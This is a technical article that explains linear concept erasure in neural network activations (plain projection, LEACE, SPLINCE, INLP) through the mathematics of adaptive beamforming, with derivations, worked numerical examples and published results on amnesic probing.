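# Removing one concept from a neural network's activations while keeping the others: lessons from adaptive beamforming

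## Sensor arrays, model activations and linear edits

Concept erasure edits the internal numbers of a neural network to remove one piece of information, such as the gender of the person a sentence describes. The edit is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the vector of numbers by a matrix and perhaps adds a constant. The hard part is preserving the other information in the vector. Avitan (2026) points out in *MANCE* that a network's representations encode many concepts that often correlate with the target, so removing the target risks damaging them.

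Radar engineers have worked on a closely related problem since the late 1950s. An adaptive beamformer combines the outputs of many sensors to keep the signal from one source unchanged while cancelling signals from others. The linear algebra is the same, and the engineers have learned a lot about how the method fails.

### What an array measures

Hearing aids use several microphones, radars use rows of antennas, and an EEG uses electrodes spread over the scalp; van der Veen (2022), in *Array Signal Processing*, treats all of these with one model. Read every sensor at the same instant and the result is a snapshot, a vector x with one entry per sensor. A wave from a distant source reaches the sensors at slightly different times. If the signal occupies only a thin band of frequencies, a short delay amounts to a phase shift, so a source at a given angle always produces the same pattern across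 the sensors, scaled by whatever the source is emitting at that moment. This pattern is the source's steering vector. With several sources the patterns simply add:

x = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + n

Here the a's are steering vectors, the s's are the source signals and n is noise. Besson, in *Introduction to Array Processing*, derives the steering vector from only the sensor positions, the wavelength and the angle of arrival. If two sensors are half a wavelength apart, a source straight ahead reaches both at once, so its steering vector is (1, 1). A source on the line through the sensors reaches one of them half a cycle before the other, so its steering vector is (1, −1).

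A beamformer multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results. Its output is wᵀx, where x is the vector of readings and w, the vector of weights, is the filter. Array engineers mostly use complex weights, but activations are real, so the plain transpose is enough here. A source with steering vector a and signal s contributes (wᵀa)s to the output, and the factor wᵀa is the filter's response to that source. Van Veen and Buckley (1988), in *Beamforming*, describe the response geometrically. It depends on the angle between w and a, and is zero when the two are perpendicular. A direction with zero or very small response is called a null. An interferer is any source other than the wanted one, so the same source can be wanted in one task and an interferer in another.

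With weights (1/2, 1/2), the response to (1, 1) is 1 and the response to (1, −1) is 0. If the wanted source straight ahead emits 3 and the interferer emits 5, the snapshot is 3(1, 1) + 5(1, −1) = (8, −2), and the filter returns 3. Averaging also reduces noise. If each sensor adds independent noise of equal power, the output has half the noise power of a single sensor. This factor, called the white noise gain, is the squared length of the filter, here 1/4 + 1/4.

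Engineers state responses in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the response's magnitude. A response of 1 is 0 dB, 0.1 is −20 dB, and 0.01 is −40 dB. The depth of a null is how far the response falls on this scale. An exact zero would be infinitely deep, which is possible only in theory.

Plain averaging removes the interferer in this example because the interferer happens to sit exactly at its null. Griffiths, in *An Introduction to Adaptive Array Processing*, moves the interferer to 30 degrees, where its wave arrives a quarter of a cycle apart at the two sensors. Averaging now weakens it by only 3 dB, so a strong interferer would still mask a weak signal. Griffiths therefore requires the weights to sum to 1, which passes the wanted source, and the response to the interferer to be 0. The solution is the pair of complex weights (1 + i)/2 and (1 − i)/2. Their squared length is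 1, compared with 1/2 for the average, so the null doubles the noise power in the output. The weight vector has to be longer the closer the interferer is to the wanted source.

Two conditions determine two weights. A larger array has extra weights (its degrees of freedom), which an adaptive beamformer sets from data. The minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamformer minimises its output power while holding its response to the wanted source at 1. The linearly constrained minimum variance (LCMV) beamformer holds several responses fixed at once. Since the wanted source must pass, the beamformer reduces power mainly by placing nulls on the interferers. It doesn't need their locations in advance, because the covariance of the readings, S, already contains their patterns.

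### Activations and concept directions

A layer of a language or vision model turns each input into a list of d numbers called the activation, again written x. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) write the activation as a sum over concepts. Each concept contributes a fixed vector multiplied by a value that depends on the text, such as whether it is about cats or how happy it is. This is the snapshot equation without the noise term. The fixed vector, called the concept direction, corresponds to the steering vector, and g denotes the direction of the concept to remove.

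The usual way to find g for a yes/no concept is to run the model on many inputs that have the concept and many that lack it, average the activations in each group, and subtract one mean from the other. The best-known example of such a difference comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that one gender vector serves for both pairs. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, a condition known as linear guardedness, if and only if every class has the same mean. For a yes/no concept, removing the difference between the two means is therefore enough to meet this condition.

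A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a concept from activations. It consists of a filter w and, usually, a threshold. The filter is easy to confuse with the concept's direction, but the two generally differ. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The filter (1, −0.75) responds to cat with 1 and to happy with 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so it reads cat perfectly even though it points along neither concept's direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate their cat and happy features the same way, and they call a filter's unwanted response to another concept "interference".

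The strong form of this linear picture, that all concepts are directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent in a circle. Whether a concept appears linear also depends on how the experimenter defines it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for "black" or "white" stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the linear picture "a useful approximation that holds in some settings", which seems about right. Gender is one of the concepts for which published work supports a linear direction, though only in particular models and layers.

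A linear edit replaces x with Px, where P is the edit matrix. (With an added constant the edit is strictly speaking affine.) The simplest choice is the plain projection, which subtracts the component of x along g:

x′ = x − g(gᵀx)/(gᵀg)

In the two-sensor example, x = (8, −2) and g = (1, −1). The edit subtracts the component 5(1, −1) and leaves (3, 3), which is 3 times the pattern (1, 1). The beamformer returned the same coefficient, 3. Both rows of P are (1/2, 1/2), the same weights the beamformer used. More generally, if a linear edit removes g completely, every row of its matrix is a filter with a null at g.

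It came out cleanly because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. The cat and happy directions are not perpendicular, so removing happy by plain projection turns the cat direction from (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48). A later layer that reads cat along (1, 0) then gets 0.64 instead of 1, but a layer that reads it with the filter (1, −0.75) still gets exactly 1, because that filter never responded to happy. The collateral damage, meaning the unintended change to a concept that should have stayed the same, therefore depends on how the rest of the network reads the activation, which the person making the edit usually does not know. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the general result that if two directions of length 1 have inner product ρ, projecting out one leaves the other with squared length 1 − ρ². Here ρ is 0.6, so the squared length is 0.64.

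Overlaps like this are unavoidable if a network uses more concept directions than it has dimensions, because at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it can work because a given text expresses only a few of the possible concepts. Garg and colleagues show that if at most k out of m concepts are active at once, a number of dimensions on the order of k² log m is enough for linear probes to read all m concepts to within a fixed error. With k fixed, m can therefore grow exponentially with d. They also show that two concept directions can overlap heavily and remain readable, provided that each is nearly perpendicular to the other's probe.

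### Why remove a concept

One reason to remove a concept from a model's activations is to find out whether the model uses it. A probe that reads part of speech from an activation shows that the information is there, but the model may ignore it. Experimenters can test this by deleting the information and checking whether the predictions get worse. *LEACE* includes this experiment on large language models, with an erasure at every layer. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to images, with an edit that sets one concept's score to zero and holds the other scores fixed. If deleting part of speech also damages word meaning, however, a drop in performance is only weak evidence that the model uses part of speech.

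Fairness is another reason to erase a concept. An employer may want a classifier that sorts biographies by profession without using gender, and erasing gender from the input is a direct way to stop a linear classifier from using it. The gender tests in *LEACE* use embeddings from BERT, an older language model. In other work, the aim is just to suppress an unwanted attribute. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, covers erasing artistic styles and objects, such as airplanes or cats, from image generators.

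### A short history

In 1959 Paul Howells filed a patent, granted in 1965 as *Intermediate frequency side-lobe canceller*, to protect a radar from jammers that were blinding it through its sidelobes, the weaker responses outside the main beam. A second antenna picked up the jamming signal, and a feedback loop adjusted this copy and subtracted it from the main signal, which kept a null on the jammer. Sidney Applebaum worked out the theory of such loops in a 1966 report that reached a journal only in 1976, according to Microwave Journal's *Phased Array Radars* (2008). *High-resolution frequency-wavenumber spectrum analysis* (Capon, 1969) applied a data-dependent method to measuring waves that cross an array, and seismologists adopted it. *An Algorithm For Linearly Constrained Adaptive Array Processing* (Frost, 1972) showed how to minimise output power while holding the response in a chosen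 direction fixed. *An alternative approach to linearly constrained adaptive beamforming* (Griffiths and Jim, 1982) then restructured the constrained problem so that the adaptive part needs no constraints.

Concept erasure is much newer than adaptive beamforming. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word embeddings and projected it out of words that should be neutral, such as most profession names. Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects away the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than chance. In 2023, *LEACE* replaced this loop with a single formula for the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness. The later SPLINCE adds a guarantee for one label the user wants to keep.

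### Where the two problems differ

An array's steering vectors follow from idealised physics. Besson lists what it leaves out, including sensors with unequal gains and air or water that distorts the wave, but an engineer can check the vectors by placing a transmitter at a known angle. No one can check a gender direction this way. Lee and colleagues note that one group of researchers defined gender through pairs such as "king" and "queen" and another through gender bias in sentences about nurses, and there is no guarantee that the two definitions yield the same direction. Even with a settled definition, researchers still have to estimate g from a finite set of examples, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that factors that co-occur with gender in those examples can contaminate the estimate. If most of the men in the sample are engineers, the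 difference of means will point partly towards engineering.

Beamformers and edits also differ in their outputs. A beamformer has many inputs and one output, so its designer can judge it by a single number. An edit returns d numbers to the network, and later layers can use any combination of them, including ones that nobody thought to protect. Those layers are also nonlinear, while linear guardedness concerns only linear classifiers. If an edit gives the activations for men and women the same mean but leaves one group more widely scattered around it, a nonlinear layer could exploit the difference even though no linear probe can.

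## Writing the removal of a concept as a beamforming problem

One way to remove "cat" from an activation is to estimate how much cat it contains and subtract that much of the cat direction. A beamformer makes the same kind of estimate for one source among many. Plain projection, LEACE and SPLINCE differ only in which beamformer they use. The derivation begins with the MVDR filter.

### The MVDR filter

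Subtract the mean from the activations, so that S is the average of xxᵀ. The average power of a filter's output is then wᵀSw, and the MVDR filter solves this problem:

minimise wᵀSw subject to wᵀg = 1

Without the constraint the answer would be w = 0, which passes nothing at all. A Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown written λ, takes care of the constraint. The task becomes to find where the gradient of the following function is zero:

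L = wᵀSw − 2λ(wᵀg − 1)

The gradient with respect to w is 2Sw − 2λg, so w = λS⁻¹g. The constraint then requires λ(gᵀS⁻¹g) = 1, which gives

w = S⁻¹g / (gᵀS⁻¹g)

The output power is 1/(gᵀS⁻¹g). This is a minimum because wᵀSw curves upwards in every direction. Van Veen and Buckley solve a slightly more general problem, in which the response to g must equal some number c, and get c times the same filter. They also point out that S always has an inverse in practice because each sensor has independent noise.

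If S is the identity matrix, so that the activations vary equally in all directions, the formula reduces to g/(gᵀg), which engineers call the matched filter. Of all filters with a response of 1 to g, it has the smallest norm and so the lowest white noise gain. When S is not the identity, the factor S⁻¹ turns the filter away from directions in which the activations vary a lot.

The covariance S includes the variation that the concept itself causes, but this doesn't affect which filter is best. We can write S = S₀ + v·ggᵀ, where v is the variance of the concept's amplitude and S₀ is the covariance of everything else. Every filter that meets the constraint has wᵀSw = wᵀS₀w + v. Since v is constant, minimising either wᵀSw or wᵀS₀w gives the same filter. Vorobyov (2013), in *Principles of minimum variance robust adaptive beamforming design*, reaches the same conclusion by inverting S explicitly.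 The equivalence holds only if S and g are exact. With estimates, the filter can start to suppress the source it should pass.

### More constraints, and the sidelobe canceller

An engineer who knows where an interferer is can demand a null there. Make g and the interferer's direction u the columns of a matrix C, and put the required responses in a vector f. The LCMV filter minimises wᵀSw subject to Cᵀw = f. Each constraint now has its own multiplier. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = S⁻¹Cλ, where λ is the vector of multipliers, and the constraints give λ = (CᵀS⁻¹C)⁻¹f. The result is

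w = S⁻¹C(CᵀS⁻¹C)⁻¹f

With f = (1, 0), the filter passes g with a response of 1 and has an exact null at u. *Direction-of-Arrival and Noise Covariance Matrix joint estimation for beamforming* (2025) uses this pair of constraints to pass one source and cancel another, and offers the MVDR filter as the alternative without the explicit null. Each column added to C, with a matching zero in f, places another null and uses up a degree of freedom. The directions must be linearly independent, since no filter can respond with 1 to g and 0 to a multiple of g.

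The generalized sidelobe canceller, which Griffiths and Jim introduced in 1982, finds the same filter by a different route. It splits the filter into a fixed part and an adaptive part:

w = w₀ − Bwₐ

The fixed part, w₀ = C(CᵀC)⁻¹f, is the filter with the smallest norm that meets the constraints, and computing it takes no data. The columns of B are perpendicular to every constrained direction, so the constraints hold for any wₐ. Engineers call B the blocking matrix because the constrained sources don't appear in Bᵀx. Finding wₐ is then an ordinary regression, in which wₐᵀ(Bᵀx) predicts the fixed filter's output as well as possible and the prediction is subtracted from that output. The solution is wₐ = (BᵀSB)⁻¹BᵀSw₀.

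If g is the only constraint, w₀ in this form is the matched filter. The MVDR filter then takes the matched filter's output and subtracts the part that a regression can predict from the rest of the activation. For a yes/no concept with g as the difference of class means, Bᵀx has the same mean in both classes because Bᵀg = 0. The predictable part therefore carries no linear information about the concept, and subtracting it only removes noise from the estimate.

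### The condition for removal

A filter can estimate a concept well without anyone knowing whether an edit built on it has removed the concept. For that, *LEACE* provides an exact test. Let z be the concept's label, and let Σ be the covariance between x and z, with one column per label. An edit Px + b achieves linear guardedness if and only if

PΣ = 0

In other words, P has to map the concept's covariance with the activation to zero. The proof starts from the fact that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all classes have the same mean. The covariance of any entry of x with a class label equals the share of examples in that class times the gap between the class mean and the overall mean, so all the covariances are zero exactly when the class means are equal. Because the edit is affine, the constant b drops out and the output's covariance with the label is PΣ.

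If all the classes have the same mean and the loss is convex, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* proves this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. Since the classes share that mean, always guessing the classifier's output there does at least as well as using the classifier. The result covers the losses used in logistic regression and least squares.

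For a yes/no concept, EleutherAI, one of the groups behind LEACE, shows in a later post that the covariance is a rescaled difference of means g. If a fraction p of the examples have the concept, Σ = p(1 − p)g, so the test simplifies to Pg = 0.

That is only d equations for the d² entries of P, and even P = 0, which destroys everything, satisfies them. LEACE selects the edit that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between x and the edited x. The solution uses whitening, a linear map that rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1. If R is the whitening matrix, with RR = S⁻¹, then

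P = I − R⁻¹(RΣ)(RΣ)⁺R

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a stand-in for the inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. The edit whitens the activation, finds the part that lies along the whitened concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. The constant b = μ − Pμ, where μ is the mean activation, keeps the overall mean where it was.

### Each row of the edit is a beamformer

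The proof in *LEACE* treats each row of P as a separate minimisation, and for one concept, each of these is an MVDR problem.

Let qᵢ be row i of I − P. On centred data, the edit subtracts qᵢᵀx from entry i of the activation, so the average squared change to that entry is qᵢᵀSqᵢ. The condition Pg = 0 requires qᵢᵀg = gᵢ, where gᵢ is entry i of g. Each row therefore solves

minimise qᵢᵀSqᵢ subject to qᵢᵀg = gᵢ

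This is the MVDR problem with a required response of gᵢ instead of 1, so the solution is gᵢ times the MVDR filter w. Stacking the rows gives

P = I − gwᵀ

The whitening formula leads to the same place. Substituting a multiple of g for Σ turns the subtracted matrix into ggᵀS⁻¹/(gᵀS⁻¹g), which is gwᵀ. With the mean restored, the edit is

x′ = x − g·wᵀ(x − μ)

The filter estimates how far the concept's amplitude is from its average, and the edit subtracts g multiplied by this estimate. Both class means then equal μ.

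Multiplying out gives Pg = g(1 − wᵀg), which is zero exactly when wᵀg = 1. So for an edit of this form, linear guardedness and the distortionless constraint are the same condition. A filter with a response of 0.9 would leave a tenth of the difference between the class means in place. The objectives also match, because the average squared size of the edit is (gᵀg)(wᵀSw), a constant times the filter's output power. Measuring length with a different inner product changes only the constant, which explains the result in *LEACE* that the same edit is smallest for every inner product.

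In a four-point example from *LEACE*, the MVDR filter recovers the label exactly. The label z and the first entry x₁ are each +1 or −1, independently, and the second entry is x₂ = x₁ + z. The concept adds z times (0, 1), so g = (0, 1). Plain projection deletes the second entry and leaves (x₁, 0), even though half of that entry's variance is unrelated to the label. The MVDR filter is (−1, 1), and its output is x₂ − x₁ = z. Subtracting this from the second entry leaves (x₁, x₁). The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for plain projection.

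Researchers who analyse brain recordings have come close to this connection. *The LDA beamformer* (Treder, Porbadnigk and colleagues, 2016) used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method for telling two groups apart, to estimate the time course of the brain's response to a stimulus. *MVPA-Light*, which describes a software toolbox for such data, cites that work for the equivalence of two-class LDA and LCMV beamforming in this setting. The LDA filter points along S₀⁻¹g, where S₀ is the covariance within each class and g is the difference of means. S⁻¹g points in the same direction, so the filter inside LEACE is the LDA filter scaled to a response of 1. *Spatiotemporal Beamforming* describes beamformers for EEG aimed at a pattern learned from training data, much as an editor learns g from labelled texts.

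In all three cases, the purpose is to read a signal out, not to erase it. No published paper appears to have applied this link to concept erasure. The beamforming interpretation of the identity P = I − gwᵀ is therefore derived from published formulas, and no experiment has yet tested whether the analogy helps in designing better edits.

### Three edits and three filters

Plain projection has the same form, with the matched filter g/(gᵀg) as w. It makes the class means equal, so it achieves linear guardedness, as LEACE does. *LEACE* makes this point about several earlier methods, including Mean Projection, which is plain projection along the difference of means.

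SPLINCE adds a constraint. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, want to erase one label, such as gender, without changing the activation's covariance with another, such as profession. If u is the direction of that second covariance, they require Pg = 0 and Pu = u, and again choose the smallest edit that qualifies. Their formula is

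P = R⁻¹V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀR

The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for everything perpendicular to Rg, the whitened concept. The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by Ru and everything perpendicular to both Rg and Ru. In whitened coordinates, the middle part of the formula moves each point parallel to Rg into the span of V.

Requiring Pu = u means that every row of I − P has zero response to u. Row i is then the smallest filter with response gᵢ to g and 0 to u, which is gᵢ times the LCMV filter. So for one concept and one protected label, SPLINCE is also P = I − gwᵀ, with the LCMV filter as w. With more protected labels, the filter needs more nulls. If the concept label and the protected label occur together in the data, u contains some of the concept to be removed, which makes it less clear what "protected" means.

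All three edits, then, move each activation along the same line, parallel to g. They differ only in how far they move it.

In the earlier example, cat is at g = (1, 0) and happy is at u = (0.6, 0.8), and the task is now to remove cat and keep happy. If happy's amplitude has variance 9 and the noise has variance 1 in every direction, then S = I + 9uuᵀ. This omits cat's own variance, which doesn't affect the filter. The inverse is S⁻¹ = I − 0.9uuᵀ, so S⁻¹g = (0.676, −0.432). Dividing by gᵀS⁻¹g = 0.676 gives the MVDR filter (1, −0.639). The LCMV filter is the earlier cat probe, (1, −0.75), because it is the only filter in two dimensions that meets both constraints.

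| Edit | Beamformer | Filter w | w in the example | Response to happy | Length of w | Happy after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | Matched filter | g/(gᵀg) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | (0, 0.8) |
| LEACE | MVDR | S⁻¹g/(gᵀS⁻¹g) | (1, −0.639) | 0.089 | 1.19 | (0.511, 0.8) |
| SPLINCE | LCMV | S⁻¹C(CᵀS⁻¹C)⁻¹f | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1.25 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Suppose an activation contains 2 units of cat and 3 of happy, so that x = (3.8, 2.4). The matched filter returns 3.8, nearly twice the true amount of cat, because its output includes some of the happy component. The MVDR filter returns 2.27 and the LCMV filter returns exactly 2. Subtracting these amounts of g from x leaves (0, 2.4), (1.53, 2.4) and (1.8, 2.4), respectively. Only the LCMV result equals 3 times the happy direction.

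Every edit leaves the second entry unchanged and replaces the first with 0, 0.639 or 0.75 times the second. The factor 0.639 is the regression coefficient from the sidelobe canceller, which gives the best prediction of the first entry from the second given all the variation in the data, including noise. The factor 0.75 is the ratio of the two entries of u, and using it keeps happy unchanged regardless of the noise. SPLINCE's exact null requires a longer filter vector, which raises the white noise gain from 1.41 under LEACE to 1.56. Total output power, excluding cat's contribution, is 4.24 for the matched filter, 1.48 for MVDR and 1.56 for LCMV.

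LEACE comes this close to protecting happy without anyone having told it about happy. It manages this because happy varies so much. If g and u both have length 1 and inner product ρ, and u's amplitude has variance q on top of unit noise, the MVDR filter's response to u works out as

wᵀu = ρ / (1 + q(1 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0.6, a variance of 100 reduces the response to 0.009, while a variance of 1 leaves it at 0.37. The filter therefore suppresses a concept more strongly when its variance in the data is higher. This suits a radar facing a powerful jammer, but a concept can matter a lot to a model and still be rare in the texts used to estimate S.

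LEACE can even harm a low-variance concept that plain projection leaves alone. Let g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), and suppose that u hardly varies but a third concept, with direction (1, 1), has variance 1. With unit noise, the MVDR filter is (1, −0.5). Its response to the third concept is 0.5, half that of plain projection, and the edit as a whole is smaller. But its response to u is −0.5, where plain projection's is 0, because the second entry, which partly cancels the third concept, also responds to u. This is the beamforming counterpart of an observation that Holsteg and colleagues describe as perhaps counterintuitive, that SPLINCE can differ from LEACE even when the two concepts are perpendicular. The edits coincide if the concepts are perpendicular after whitening, meaning gᵀS⁻¹u = 0, because the MVDR filter then already has a null at u.

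### When plain projection is already optimal

Plain projection is popular because it needs only g. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) study plain projection along the difference of means, a standard recipe for removing a concept or behaviour from what a language model or image generator produces. They prove that it is a special case of LEACE. If the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, no affine edit that removes the concept's covariance with the activation makes a smaller average squared change. The equivalent result in beamforming is that the MVDR filter becomes the matched filter when S = I.

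The filter formula shows that the matched and MVDR filters agree whenever Sg is a multiple of g, that is, when g is an eigenvector of the covariance S. The identity covariance meets this condition, but so does any other covariance with g as an eigenvector. In the cat and happy example, Sg = (4.24, 4.32), which is far from a multiple of (1, 0). There is no general reason to expect a concept direction in a real network to be an eigenvector of S. When *LEACE* removed part of speech from language models, an edit that ignored the covariance hurt their predictions considerably more than LEACE did.

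Gaintseva and colleagues extend the argument to reversing a concept instead of removing it. For a single concept that each example either has or lacks, the smallest affine edit that flips the sign of the concept's covariance with the activation is P = I − 2gwᵀ, where w is the same MVDR filter used for removal. The edit subtracts the filter's estimate of the concept twice, so g becomes −g.

### What a later layer receives

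The concept to remove plays opposite roles in the two halves of the edit. For the filter w, cat is the source to pass and happy is an interferer that contaminates the estimate. For a later layer that receives the edited activation, cat is a source that the edit has nulled and happy is a signal that should arrive intact. This reversal matters when applying a rule from beamforming, because protecting happy means giving w a null at happy, and removing cat exactly requires w to pass cat without distortion.

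Applying the edit to u gives

Pu = u − g(wᵀu)

The collateral damage to u is g multiplied by wᵀu, the filter's response to u, so it always points along g, the direction of the removed concept. A layer with filter r has response rᵀu to happy before the edit and rᵀu − (rᵀg)(wᵀu) after it. If r is happy's own direction, (0.6, 0.8), the response falls from 1 to 0.64 under plain projection and to 0.95 under LEACE, and stays at 1 under SPLINCE. If r is (0, 1.25), which has a null at cat, the response stays at 1 under all three edits.

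For that layer, the edit replaces r with r − (rᵀg)w. This is the structure of the sidelobe canceller that Howells patented for radar. The layer's original filter r corresponds to the main antenna, w to the second antenna and cat to the jammer. The gain rᵀg scales w's response to cat to match r's, so that subtracting one from the other cancels cat. Van Veen and Buckley explain that cancelling an interferer in such a system requires this match. Unlike the radar, which has one main antenna, an edited activation passes to many filters at once. The same w works for all of them because the gain rᵀg comes from each layer's own filter, so the edit itself doesn't depend on r.

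So far r has been fixed. A probe retrained on the edited activations is a different matter. Let P₁ and P₂ be two edits that remove the same g with different filters. Multiplying them out, and using the fact that both filters have response 1 to g, gives

P₁P₂ = P₁

Anyone with the output of one edit can therefore compute the output of the other, so the two outputs contain the same information in different coordinates. Holsteg and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for classifiers. A linear or logistic regression retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after any projection that removes the same subspace, so SPLINCE, LEACE and plain projection are interchangeable in that case. The choice of w matters when the component that reads the edited activations is frozen, as the later layers of a language model usually are, or is retrained with a penalty on large weights.

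A retrained probe can therefore miss collateral damage of the form g(wᵀu). In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure interference between two concepts as the relative fall in how well a probe recovers one after LEACE has erased the other. They retrain the probe on the edited activations. In the cat and happy example, suppose cat adds g to half of the activations at random and the probe is a least-squares regression. The probe explains 89.3% of the variance in happy before the edit and 85.2% after it, a relative fall of about 5%. The fall is the same for all three edits, even though a frozen layer reading along (0.6, 0.8) would lose 36% of its response under one of them and none under another.

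## Estimating the concept's direction and the covariance

The formulas for the edit assume that g and S are known, but an experimenter has to estimate both from a finite sample of activations. An error in g leaves part of the concept in the activation, and an error in S makes the edit disturb other concepts more than necessary. If g and S don't match each other, the filter can leave most of the concept in place, a failure well known in beamforming.

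### How accurate the direction has to be

Let the estimated direction ĝ be at an angle e to the true direction g. The edit places an exact null at ĝ rather than at g, so plain projection along ĝ removes only the part of g that lies along ĝ. If g has length 1, what remains has length sin e. An error of 10 degrees leaves 17% of the difference between the class means (−15 dB), and an error of 1 degree leaves 1.7% (−35 dB). Reaching −40 dB requires an angle of 0.57 degrees.

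Whether 17% matters depends on how strong the concept was originally. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the two classes are equally common, and their means are five standard deviations apart. The best linear classifier is then right 99% of the time. After a projection that is 10 degrees off, the means are still 0.87 standard deviations apart, and a classifier retrained on the edited activations is right 67% of the time. With an error of 1 degree, the retrained classifier's accuracy is 52%, close to chance.

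### Why a classifier's weights are the wrong direction

Training a classifier for the concept and using its weights as ĝ can easily make this angle badly wrong. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers against a similar mistake. A surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where a brain function is located could cut in the wrong place, because the weights form a filter and can be large where the signal is absent.

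In one of their examples, two channels record brain activity under two conditions. The first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both, so the difference in means is g = (3, 0). Within each condition, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The second channel gets the larger weight, even though its mean doesn't depend on the condition, because it helps to cancel noise in the first.

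In the same example, projecting out the weights instead of g leaves most of the mean difference in place. (This calculation is an addition to the example.) The angle between the weights (1, 2) and the mean difference (3, 0) is 63 degrees, so the projection leaves (2.4, −1.2), or 89% of the mean difference's length. This cuts it by only 1 dB, and a retrained classifier's accuracy falls only from 99% to 90%. Projecting out g deletes the first channel, leaves the second unchanged and reduces every linear classifier to chance.

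Haufe and colleagues also prove that multiplying a filter by the covariance turns it back into a direction. For a single filter the result is Sw/(wᵀSw), and substituting the MVDR filter gives exactly g. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this conversion to magnetic recordings, because a decoder may put weight on a source with no relevant signal just to cancel correlated noise. For concept erasure, the difference of class means is a more direct estimate because it needs no classifier. A classifier trained with regularisation, or stopped early, is not quite the MVDR filter, so converting its weights gives a direction that is slightly off.

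### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) projects out classifier weights, which is why it has to repeat the step many times. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) noted that a new classifier can often still predict the concept after one projection. They attributed this to several directions each partly capturing the concept, and concluded that gender in word embeddings spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

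A simpler explanation is the angle between the filter and the direction. Each round multiplies the size of the remaining mean difference by the sine of the angle between it and the new filter. If that angle were 63 degrees every time, as in the brain example, it would take 21 rounds to reduce the difference to a tenth of its original size. The number of rounds would then be a poor measure of how many dimensions the concept fills.

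Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested this on the same gender data in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. A single projection along the difference of means was enough to guard gender linearly, while INLP needed 10 to 15. They give another reason why INLP's classifiers miss the mean difference. INLP often uses support vector machines, which place their boundary based mainly on the points nearest the gap between the classes, whereas the mean depends on every point.

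Directions chosen by hand do poorly too. Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions, each the difference between two words, such as "woman" minus "man", and a linear classifier could still sort words by gender bias with 80.7% accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP reduced the accuracy to 54.4%. Ravfogel and colleagues took this as evidence for learning many directions from data, but the later result with a single mean difference suggests instead that ten word pairs are a poor sample for estimating the average difference between 7,500 male-biased and 7,500 female-biased words.

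Each unnecessary projection deletes something else. In the earlier example, the cat probe was (1, −0.75). Projecting it out leaves the happy direction unchanged but turns the cat direction from (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 times the happy direction. All that remains of cat now lies along happy, so the second classifier finds that direction and the second projection deletes happy too. With more dimensions the loss is less complete, but each round still removes a direction.

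Published results differ on how much removing a concept lowers accuracy on other tasks. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from BERT representations of biographies, training 300 classifiers in sequence, and accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With LEACE, which removes one direction, it fell from 79.3% to 78.1% after the profession classifier was refitted. The comparison slightly favors LEACE, because the INLP run also tried to remove gender within each profession, which is harder.

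The damage is clearer in amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property by deleting it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP on the base version of BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They deleted 738 directions to remove the grammatical role of each word (its dependency label). Even for a yes/no property, whether a word begins a phrase, they deleted 36 directions, although deleting one is enough to make the means of the two classes equal.

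*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of these experiments with all three methods. Mean projection is the multi-class form of plain projection, with one direction per class. The table gives the model's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any edit.

| Property removed | Directions, INLP | Directions, other two | INLP | Random directions, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
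|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 779 | 41 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 765 | 45 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 12 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

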